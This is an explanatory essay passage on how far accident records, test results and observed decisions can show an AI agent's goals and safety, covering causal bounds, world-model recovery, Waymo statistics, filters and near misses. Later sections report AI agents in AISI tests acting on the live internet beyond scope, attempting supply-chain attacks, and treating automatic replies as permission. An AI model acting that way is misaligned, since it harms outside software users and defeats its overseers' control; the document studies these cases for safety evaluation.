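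The models differ only for patients in states 2, 3 and 5. These patients had a blood pressure of 0 whenever anyone treated them, so the records don't show how they respond at 1. Adding more patients of the same kind would not help. The hospital could instead show the agent some patients who take the second drug and see what it recommends, which is a stress test of the kind described in "Equal test scores, different results when conditions change". This would show what the agent chooses under this one change, if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

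### How wide the range is

Records of an agent's past decisions narrow the possibilities for what it will prefer in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues measure that preference with the preference gap, which is treatment 1's success rate under the new conditions minus treatment 2's, both according to the agent's internal model. The agent prefers treatment 1 if the gap is positive.

The second drug changes nothing for the 2/5 of patients who already have a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half of them, or 1/5 of all patients. For the other 3/5 of patients, each treatment might work for all, some or none of them.

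| | Successes that the records fix | Patients with unknown results | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 to 1 |
| Treatment 0 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 to 4/5 |

To find the smallest possible gap in favour of a treatment, take its lowest possible success rate and subtract the other treatment's highest:

smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 = 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4

smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 = 1/5 − 1 = −0.8

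The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and +0.8. Without the records, it could be anywhere from −1 to +1, so the records remove 40 percent of the range but don't settle which treatment the agent should choose. Model B gives a gap of −0.4, and Model A gives +0.6. A gap of +0.8 requires a third model, in which treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 works only for patients in state 4.

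These figures depend on the agent's internal model matching the old setting exactly. When Bellot and colleagues let the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, a random search over such models lowered the two bounds to about −0.55 and −0.88.

### When an observer can rule out a choice

Theorem 1 of the same paper gives the general rule for a change that fixes a variable Z at a known value z. Let P_d stand for the frequencies observed when the agent chooses d, and let Y = 1 mean success. If the agent has no other information about the case, an observer can rule out the choice d* if some other choice d satisfies

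P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z)

The left side is the lowest possible success rate of d after the change, and the right side is the highest possible success rate of d*. If no alternative satisfies the inequality, d* is the best choice under some internal model that fits the records.

In the medical example, treatment 1's lead among patients who already have a blood pressure of 1 equals 20 percent of all patients. But 60 percent of patients have a blood pressure of 0, and their unknown results after the change could cancel that lead. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 worked for 70 of them and treatment 0 for 40. After the change, treatment 1 would work for at least 70 patients in 100 and treatment 0 for at most 50, so every grounded agent would choose treatment 1. Records are therefore most useful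 for predicting choices when the new condition was already common in the old setting.

It is harder to rule out a choice if the agent sees other information c about a patient before it chooses, such as the result of a blood test. The two sides of the inequality become

lowest success rate of d = P_d(c, z, Y = 1) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

highest success rate of d* = (P_d*(c, z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z)) / (P_d*(c, z) + 1 − P_d*(z))

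The denominators are larger than P(c, z) because patients whose Z was different might also have had test result c if Z had been z. Suppose that 5 percent of patients have both test result c and a blood pressure of 1, and that 10 percent have a blood pressure of 0. Even if treatment 1 had always worked for that 5 percent and treatment 0 had always failed, treatment 1's success rate could be as low as 5/15, or one third, and treatment 0's could be as high as 10/15, or two thirds. An observer could therefore never rule out either treatment for patients with this test result, unless evidence outside the records showed that blood pressure does not affect the test.

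### More settings, and changes that nobody specifies

Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several settings. Each setting supplies a lowest and a highest possible success rate for every choice. The observer may combine the lowest rate of d from one setting with the highest rate of d* from another:

smallest gap = largest value, over settings i and j, of (lowest rate of d from i − highest rate of d* from j)

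An invented example shows how much this can help. A hospital plans a change that will fix both blood pressure and blood sugar at 1. In its old records, 30 of every 100 patients have both at 1, and among them treatment 1 works for 25 and treatment 0 for 10. In the worst case, after the change treatment 0 would work for all of the other 70 patients and treatment 1 for none, so the gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 25 − (10 + 70), or −55 points. At a second hospital, a drug already fixes every patient's blood pressure at 1, and 90 of every 100 patients also have a blood sugar of 1. Treatment 1 works for 70 of those 90 and treatment 0 for 40. For an agent also grounded in the second hospital, the gap is at least 70 − (40 + 10), or +20 points, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

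The second hospital helps because it already has half of the planned change. Under Theorem 2, adding such a setting never widens the bounds. But a hundred more hospitals with the same patient mix as the first would have left the bound at −55.

Both theorems assume that people can state the change exactly. Theorem 3 concerns an agent that learns only that the causes of some variable will be different, but not how. The preference gap can then be anything from −1 to +1, whatever the records contain.

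In an extreme case, treatment 1 has cured every patient so far and treatment 0 has cured nobody. These results fit an internal model in which treatment 1 works for each patient only at the blood pressure that patient happened to have, and treatment 0 works only at the opposite one. If the unknown change gives every patient the opposite blood pressure, treatment 1 will fail for everyone and treatment 0 will cure everyone. An agent that had this model and expected such a change would switch to treatment 0, despite treatment 1's perfect record.

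Partial information about a change can make some prediction possible again. Suppose the hospital knows that 90 percent of its new patients will have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 percent before, but does not know why. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least about −0.55 among the new patients with a blood pressure of 1. Their lower bound on the gap in favour of treatment 0 is −1, which is uninformative.

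Few people would expect training to produce the contrived model in which every cure depends on a coincidence. The bounds still include it, because they include every model that fits the records and assign no probabilities. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation. If the bounds don't rule out a choice, that is only weak evidence that the agent will make it. Training can strongly favour one solution among many that fit the same examples, as the experiments on narrow and broad misbehaviour in language models showed.

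When the bounds do rule out a choice, they rule it out for every internal model that fits, provided the other assumptions hold. An agent may ignore small differences in expected results. In the example with 90 patients, treatment 1 is guaranteed to lead by 20 points, but an agent that ignores differences below 25 points might still not choose it. The theory also assumes unlimited data and does not cover feedback, in which an outcome changes its own causes. It does not use anything a language model writes about its plans. Bellot and colleagues point out that an agent's answers about what it would do, which are easy to get, may not match its later actions.

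### Whether the agent's model treats people fairly

An observer might also want to know whether, in an agent's internal model, the result of a decision depends on a person's sex or race. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of fairness, which compares a person's result with the one they would have had as a member of another group.

Suppose an agent assigns unemployed people to a training course, and 70 percent of the men who take it find work. The fairness gap is the share of these same men who would have found work if they had been women, according to the agent's model, minus 70 percent. Theorem 5 states that, if E is the observed success rate,

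−E ≤ fairness gap ≤ 1 − E

The records never show the same person as both a man and a woman, so the first term could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. In this case, that puts the gap anywhere between −70 and +30 percentage points. The range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so observing behaviour alone can never show that the agent's model is unfair in this sense, or that it is close to fair.

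Discrimination in results can still be measured despite the theorem. A log with everyone's sex and outcome shows whether women on the course find work less often than men. But switching to another causal definition of fairness may not help. One such definition uses the direct effect, which is how the result would change if someone altered only the protected attribute and held all other variables fixed. Bellot and colleagues derive a range for this effect that is at least 100 points wide and also always includes zero.

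The agent's estimate of harm is more constrained. Harm here means the share of people for whom the chosen decision fails and another would have worked. In the medical example before the second drug, treatment 1 fails for 40 percent of patients and treatment 0 works for 40 percent. So in any internal model that fits, choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms between 0 and 40 percent of patients.

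### Many goals fit the same behaviour

In the medical example, the observer knows that the agent is trying to maximise recovery. In practice, training may have produced an agent with a different goal that usually leads to the same actions, such as improving a health indicator that is usually good when patients recover.

Bellot and colleagues show how this widens the bounds. Suppose that among patients who recover, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, the agent's own indicator is good at least 90 percent of the time. Treatment 1 works for all patients who already have a blood pressure of 1, who make up 2/5 of the total, so under treatment 1 the indicator must be good for at least 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent, of all patients. Under treatment 0, it might be good for everyone. Treatment 1's advantage, as measured by the indicator, can then be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, instead of −0.4.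 If nothing connects the indicator with recovery, the bound falls to −1.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and train an agent to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from the behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it.

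Many reward functions fit any given record of an agent's decisions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits every record because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent would make the same choices in any new setting. The ambiguity that matters for safety is between reward functions that agree in every situation the agent has met but differ in others.

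The same choice can also come from different combinations of goal and expectation. Suppose an operation cures 80 percent of patients and a drug cures 60 percent. The table describes two agents that both choose the operation.

| | Expected cure rate of the operation | Expected cure rate of the drug | Goal | Why the operation is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with correct figures | 80% | 60% | Cure the patient | 80% is more than 60% |
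| Agent with swapped figures | 60% | 80% | Keep the patient ill | 40% stay ill, compared with 20% |

If someone corrects the swapped figures, the agent that aims to keep patients ill will switch to the drug. Grounding excludes this agent because its figures are wrong about the setting where people observed it. For the same reason, inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with a known model of the world. Even then, one setting is generally not enough to determine the agent's reward function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can fully determine the reward function only by knowing the agent's optimal behaviour in multiple environments.

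### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

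A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end were equal in every training level, so scores from those levels could not show which goal an agent had learned. Scores from the first hospital likewise could not distinguish the models that relied on x1 from those that relied on x2. A single level with the coin elsewhere separates the two goals, and including some such levels in training made the failure less common.

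CoinRun agents are small networks by current standards, and their mistake was harmless. More recent experiments on emergent misalignment show a similar ambiguity in language models, because the examples of bad advice were consistent with both narrow and broad misbehaviour. It is less clear that a language model has a single goal that explains all its behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning may not apply as neatly as it does to an agent in a video game.

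### Recovering an agent's model of the world

Richens and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about agents that can carry out many different goals. If an agent is competent at enough goals that take several steps, an observer can work out a "world model" from its behaviour, which here means the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The proof describes a way to extract these probabilities by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push has a 70 percent chance of opening it. The observer gives the robot a goal it can reach in two ways, both of which involve pushing the door ten times. It can press a red button and have the door open at most k times, or press a green button and have it open more than k times. The robot has to press a button before pushing, so a competent robot presses the one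 with the better chance of success.

| k | Chance that the door opens at most k times | Chance that it opens more than k times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The robot switches from green to red at k = 7, so the observer concludes that the door opens about 7 times in 10. With ten pushes, a door that opens 72 percent of the time would give the same switching point. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70 for a door that opens 70 percent of the time and at 72 for the other, so the observer can estimate the probability more precisely from goals with more pushes.

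Competence has an exact meaning in the theorem. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have, for goals with up to n steps. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points when n = 101 and about 0.75 points when n = 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense while its behaviour contains almost no information about an accident that follows one action in a thousand.

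Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is far simpler than a hospital or the internet.

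The original proof covers agents that never choose at random and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because with δ = 1/2 the robot could count as competent without any information about the door. If it tossed a coin to decide between red and green, it would succeed half the time for every k, which is always at least half of the best possible chance.

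### Where the recovery fails

An agent that only pursues immediate results does not need a world model. It only has to pick the action most likely to produce the desired next state, so it makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90 and 10 percent of the time or 51 and 50 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on one-step goals gives no useful bounds on these probabilities.

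An agent is also likely to be competent at some goals and not others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent is not competent at the relevant goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment that explains its behaviour as well as the true one. It also argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at critical steps, such as a bottleneck that every route must pass through. An observer can trust a model inferred from the agent's behaviour at those steps, but needs outside checks for the rest.

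Watching an agent can be less informative than giving it chosen goals. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) studies how much of an agent's poor performance comes from errors in the learned world model it plans with. The paper constructs a family of environments that all produce the same record, even over unlimited episodes, but have different answers to this question. If the agent falls 10 points short of the best possible score, the whole shortfall may come from errors in the world model in one environment and from poor planning in another. A developer who had only the record would not know which part to repair. The world model may even be exactly right about everything in the record, because the environments can differ only in the effects of actions the agent never tried.

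The recovery theorem also does not resolve the medical example, because it recovers how often each result follows each available action. Models A and B give the same frequencies for those results, but different predictions for what happens when something outside the agent's control fixes a patient's blood pressure. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that when two variables change at the same moment, the recovered probabilities usually cannot show which affects the other. An agent can pursue any goal in its usual environment without knowing this, but may need to know it when the environment changes. If giving the second drug were one of the agent's own actions, the world model would include the drug's effects. But the observer would then have to establish that the agent is competent at goals that involve the drug, which means testing the agent in the new condition.

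### What a recovered world model leaves open about goals

In this method the observer chooses the goals, so the agent's responses show how well it can pursue a goal it is given, but not what it does without one. Suppose two agents carry out every assigned task equally well. When they have no task, one waits and the other copies the company's files to an outside server. An observer using the either-or goals would recover the same world model from both.

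A more accurate world model does not make a good goal more likely, since an agent can use the same model to plan a delivery or a theft. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The recovered model helps identify the agent's goal, because inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of the world as an input. The observer would also need to see the agent pursue its own goal in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun, that takes only a level with the coin in a new place. For an agent that manages a company's files, it might take a situation in which the agent could steal data without anyone noticing. The company may never think to create that situation, or may consider it too dangerous to create with real data.

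## What a record without accidents leaves open

An AI system may run for years without causing serious harm because it is safe, or because it fails so rarely that it has not failed yet. It may also have made many mistakes that a filter or a person stopped before they did damage. We can't tell these cases apart from the accident record alone, because it is empty in all of them.

### How high the failure rate could still be

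Statisticians can calculate the highest failure rate that is plausible after a clean record. Suppose that every case has the same chance p of a serious failure, and that the cases are independent, so a failure in one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n

If p were high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

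highest plausible p ≈ 3/n

After 100 X-rays without a serious mistake, a system's rate of serious mistakes could still be about 3 percent. After 10,000, it could still be about 0.03 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a serious mistake. At a hospital that sees 1,000 cases a year, a system that makes a serious mistake in 1 of 10,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of making none in its first year.

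Statisticians call this a limit with 95 percent confidence, because the method sets the limit too low less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular system is below the limit also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent.

The method still works when there have been failures, but the 3 rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

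The bound also holds only if the log contains every failure and the cases are independent. If a hospital runs the same 100 X-rays through the system ten times and gets the same answers each time, its 1,000 results cover only 100 independent cases. The bound is then 3 percent, not the 0.3 percent that the formula would give with n = 1,000.

### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

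Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a record without any deaths. Waymo does not yet publish fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant comparison in the areas where it drives.

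It does publish the number of crashes that caused serious injury or death, which are more common. In three cities it recorded none.

| | Los Angeles | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (millions) | 67.1 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Highest plausible rate per million miles (3/n) | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Human drivers' rate per million miles | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Chance of no such crash at the human rate | below 0.01% | 3% | 15% |

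Waymo estimates a 100 percent reduction in all three cities, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly. In Los Angeles, the highest plausible rate for its cars is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, it is above the human rate, so the clean record there does not show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Choosing only the cities that happen to have no crashes also makes the fleet look safer than it is. Across all five cities, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the highest plausible rate is about 0.03 per million miles (7.8/271.3), compared with 0.21 for human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries on these roads. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules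 require, and it publishes the data others need to repeat the analysis.

The result applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. None of the cities has appreciable snowfall, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and it relies on tests before release to judge each new version. If a new version had driven 10 million miles without a serious injury, the upper limit on its serious injury rate would be 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human rate.

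### Rare in tests, common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an estimate of risk can be when a dangerous condition is rare in tests but common in use. In a black-box evaluation, the tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner encounters snow on nearly every trip.

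Let ε be the probability of the dangerous condition in a test and δ its probability in use. Loss is a measure of harm from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the model's average loss in the dangerous condition and its average loss otherwise. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except in the dangerous condition. The tester runs m random tests and estimates the average loss in use. Whatever method the tester chooses, for at least one of the two models the average error will be at least

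(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose that snow comes up in 1 of 1,000 tests and in 30 percent of trips, and that the unsafe car always crashes in snow and never otherwise. Then ε = 0.001, δ = 0.3 and L = 1. The average loss in use is 0 for the safe car and 0.3 for the unsafe one. After 150 tests, the bound is

(0.3 × 1/4) × 0.999^150 ≈ 0.075 × 0.861 ≈ 0.065

A set of 150 random tests has an 86 percent chance of including no snow. If that happens, both cars produce the same results, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. An estimate of 0 is right for the safe car but wrong by 0.3 for the unsafe one. An estimate of 0.15 is wrong by 0.15 for both, which is the smallest worst-case error possible. Multiplying 0.15 by 86 percent gives about 0.13. This is twice Srivastava's figure because the published proof is looser than it needs to be.

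The tester would not have learned from the 3/n rule that the car was unsafe. After 150 tests without a crash, the rule gives an upper limit of 2 percent on the crash rate. That limit is correct for the test conditions, in which the unsafe car crashes in 0.1 percent of tests, but the same car crashes on 30 percent of trips in actual use.

More tests do help. A tester needs 1,000 random tests on average to encounter snow once, while 2,996 are enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one snowy test and 4,606 for a 99 percent chance. But one snowy test is enough to reveal the failure only if the car fails every time it snows. If it fails in one snowy trip out of ten, the tester needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. About 30 tests in snow would give the same chance, so a tester who suspects the right condition can avoid almost all of that work.

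If the tests never include snow, ε is 0 and (1 − ε)^m stays at 1 however large m becomes. This is the only case in which the danger is not identifiable from the tests. For any ε above 0, enough tests could reveal the danger, although the number needed may be more than anyone can run.

Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each test based on earlier results. In the worst case, the model's dangerous inputs are scattered without any pattern, so this tester finds them no faster than by guessing. The bound is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.0002 in the example. This is small because inputs scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. The theorem therefore does not show that well-chosen tests would miss a danger as common as snow.

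A further theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can be unsafe throughout its use while no tester with realistic computing power can tell it from a safe one by its inputs and outputs. The section "Evidence from inside the model and from its records" covers Srivastava's calculation of how much testing is necessary with a probe of the model's internal workings.

Srivastava and Sah later cited such results as evidence that certain safety properties may be "undecidable" from black-box outcomes. In computer science, a question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. The theorems show something weaker, because one describes a limit that shrinks as the number of tests grows, and the cryptographic one applies only to testers with limited computing power. Srivastava also warns that the bounds concern models built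 to be as hard to test as possible and do not imply that ordinary trained models hide dangers this way.

### What a safeguard hides

A record can also stay clean because something outside the model catches its mistakes. Suppose that in 1 of 10 cases, System A produces an output or action that would do harm if nothing stopped it. A filter checks every output and action, and misses 1 in 1,000 of the harmful ones. System B produces a harmful output or action in 1 of 10,000 cases and has no filter.

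| Out of 1,000,000 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 100,000 | 100 |
| Attempts that the filter stops | 99,900 | no filter |
| Cases of harm | 100 | 100 |
| Cases of harm if the filter misses 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

Both records show harm in 1 of 10,000 cases. If the filter gets worse and misses 1 attempt in 10, System A causes harm in 1 of 100 cases, while System B's rate stays the same. The filter might get worse if users discover a wording it does not recognise, or if the company starts selling the system in a language the filter handles badly.

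The reason the records match is that

harm rate = attempt rate × miss rate

and a count of accidents reveals only the product. An attempt rate of 1 in 100 with a miss rate of 1 in 100 would give the same record again.

The company can work out both the attempt rate and the miss rate if it also logs what the filter stops. System A's log would then contain 99,900 blocked attempts and 100 cases of harm, which gives an attempt rate of 100,000 in 1,000,000 and a miss rate of 100 in 100,000. Filters also stop harmless outputs, so someone has to check a sample of the blocks. A short list of blocks is reassuring only if the company would have noticed the attempts that got through.

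The log of blocked attempts is also informative much sooner. After 1,000 cases, each system has a 90 percent chance of having caused no harm, but System A's filter will have stopped about 100 attempts.

A safeguard can be a person, like the reader who corrected 14 of the second hospital's X-ray results before anyone logged them. Long use of the AI could make such a reader less careful or less practised, as Wang and Baiocchi's framework allows. The AI would then be weakening the safeguard its record depends on.

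### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard worked, an attempt failed or someone was lucky. Airlines have collected reports of these events for decades, since near misses are far more frequent than crashes and often have the same causes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a report of this kind in August 2026. AISI regularly gives AI agents hacking challenges on simulated networks. In July, according to OpenAI, AISI also gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. The task named the simulated networks as the target, but according to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, there were 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges.

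In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. It created an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

A list of accidents from those 122 attempts would be empty, and the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the accident rate at about 2.5 percent. That limit would be too low to trust, because the attempts involved only two challenges and were hardly independent. The list of near misses shows what the agents tried and which obstacle stopped them, and it also led to repairs. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI is adding monitoring that can stop such actions as they happen, and is reviewing its tests so that containment does not depend on a model's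 own restraint.

The number of near misses is harder to interpret than their content. If reports double in a year, the system may have become more dangerous, or staff may have started to look more closely. To turn the number into an accident rate, we need to know how often the last obstacle would fail, and 19 failed attempts are too few to estimate that precisely. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16 percent by the rule of three (3/19).

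### Breaking a safeguard on purpose

Engineers can use fault injection to make a safeguard fail in a controlled setting and watch what the rest of the system does, instead of waiting for a failure to happen. They might switch off a filter, delay its output or feed it corrupted data.

Testing with the filter off and every action simulated quickly separates System A from System B. System A attempts harm in 1 of 10 cases, so 29 tests have a 95 percent chance of showing at least one attempt. System B would probably show none in 1,000 tests. Partial failures are also worth testing, such as when the filter stops responding. A well-designed system then takes no action, while a badly designed one carries on as if the filter had approved.

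Many organisations use several safeguards in a row, assuming that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 1 harmful attempt in 100. If their misses are independent, both fail on only 1 attempt in 10,000. But both filters may be built on the same language model, and both may fail to recognise harmful instructions in an unusual encoding, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

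A simple model of it splits each filter's misses into a share β that comes from a common cause and a remainder that is independent. If q is the miss rate of each filter,

both miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.5, this gives 0.005 + 0.000025, or about 1 in 200, fifty times the figure for independent filters. Even with β = 0.1, the result is about 1 in 900. Testing each filter separately would give a miss rate of 1 in 100 whatever the value of β, so engineers can estimate β only by sending the same harmful attempts through both filters and counting how often both fail.

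A single cause can also affect a model and its safeguards at the same time. AISI notes that as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, both sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) and monitoring may become less reliable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If System A's attempt rate rose to 1 in 5 and its filter began missing 1 in 10 attempts, it would cause harm in 1 of 50 cases, two hundred times as often as its record suggests.

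### Tests with the safeguards off

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI based the test on the July incident and similar ones. The model received a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the network, websites and people, so the model's actions could not reach a real system. AISI wrote 100 such scenarios and ran each five times.

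OpenAI normally protects GPT-6 Astra with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking. AISI switched these off to see what the model itself would do. In 29 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to put malicious code into an outside project. The figure was 6 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a false account, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

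The 29 percent is an attempt rate, like System A's 1 in 10, and it applies only to scenarios that AISI designed to bring out this behaviour. Estimating the rate of harm in use would also require knowing how often such situations arise and how often the other safeguards fail. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tasks resembles the scenarios and that the classifiers miss 1 attempt in 100. The model would get an attack past them in about 3 of every 10 million tasks. If the classifiers missed half of the attempts, it would do so in about 150 of every 10 million. Souly and colleagues think it likely that the classifiers would have blocked much of the behaviour, but the test did not measure how much.

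Clearer instructions also worked as a safeguard. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. This is a clear improvement, but the remaining rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent if the runs were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

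In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs, but no human answered. It always got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission. A company that counts "the agent asks before acting" among its safeguards should therefore check whether a person answers the agent's requests.

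In its own tests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both this result and AISI's can be true, because the tasks differ. Suppose that in ordinary work the older model misbehaves seriously in 2 of 1,000 tasks and the newer one in 1, but that in scenarios like AISI's the older model does so in 60 of 1,000 and the newer one in 290. The newer model would then misbehave more often overall if such scenarios made up more than about 0.4 percent of its work. As in the snow example, few ordinary tasks contain the dangerous condition.

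Souly and colleagues think the main limitation of their test is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The next section covers this problem.

Another AISI test shows that it matters which safeguards are off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI told several models to take control of a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newest model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

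Here AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The company's network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff, who would normally respond to an attack. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The test shows what the models can do when someone orders an attack and no staff respond, but not how often they would attack without such an order, which was the question in September, or how often a good security team would stop them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

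### Engineering evidence and shorter records

An engineer might object that nobody demands a record this long for other machines. Cities open new bridges without centuries of traffic records because engineers have tested the steel and calculated the loads. Waiting can also lead to more harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

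Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, to decide whether a new version is ready. It does not rely on its crash record for that decision, but uses the record later to check the argument. Part of its earlier evidence came from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

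Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence can shorten the record. Suppose that assessors consider only two possibilities. Either a system is sound and fails in 1 of 100,000 cases, or it has a hidden defect and fails in 1 of 1,000. Each case without a failure makes the defect slightly less likely:

odds that it is sound after n clean cases = earlier odds × (0.99999/0.999)^n

| Probability of a defect before any cases | Clean cases needed to reduce it to 1% |
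|---|---|
| 50% | about 4,600 |
| 10% | about 2,400 |
| 2% | about 700 |

If engineering tests have already reduced the probability of a defect from 50 to 10 percent, the assessors need only about half as many accident-free cases. The calculation is sound, but its result depends on the starting probability. A company that simply declares itself 98 percent sure that its system has no defect could cut the required number of cases by more than four fifths, so an outsider should ask how often the assessors' earlier judgements were right.

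The engineering evidence also has to cover the conditions that matter. Neither testing a car's brakes on dry roads nor making 4,600 dry trips provides much evidence against a defect that appears in snow. The starting probability is especially hard to justify for language models, because developers train them and cannot calculate their behaviour from a design the way engineers calculate the load on a bridge.

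A failure is much stronger evidence than a clean case. In this example, a failure is a hundred times as likely with the defect as without it, so a single failure would lower assessors' confidence that the system is sound from 99 percent to about 50 percent.

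## Behaviour that depends on being tested

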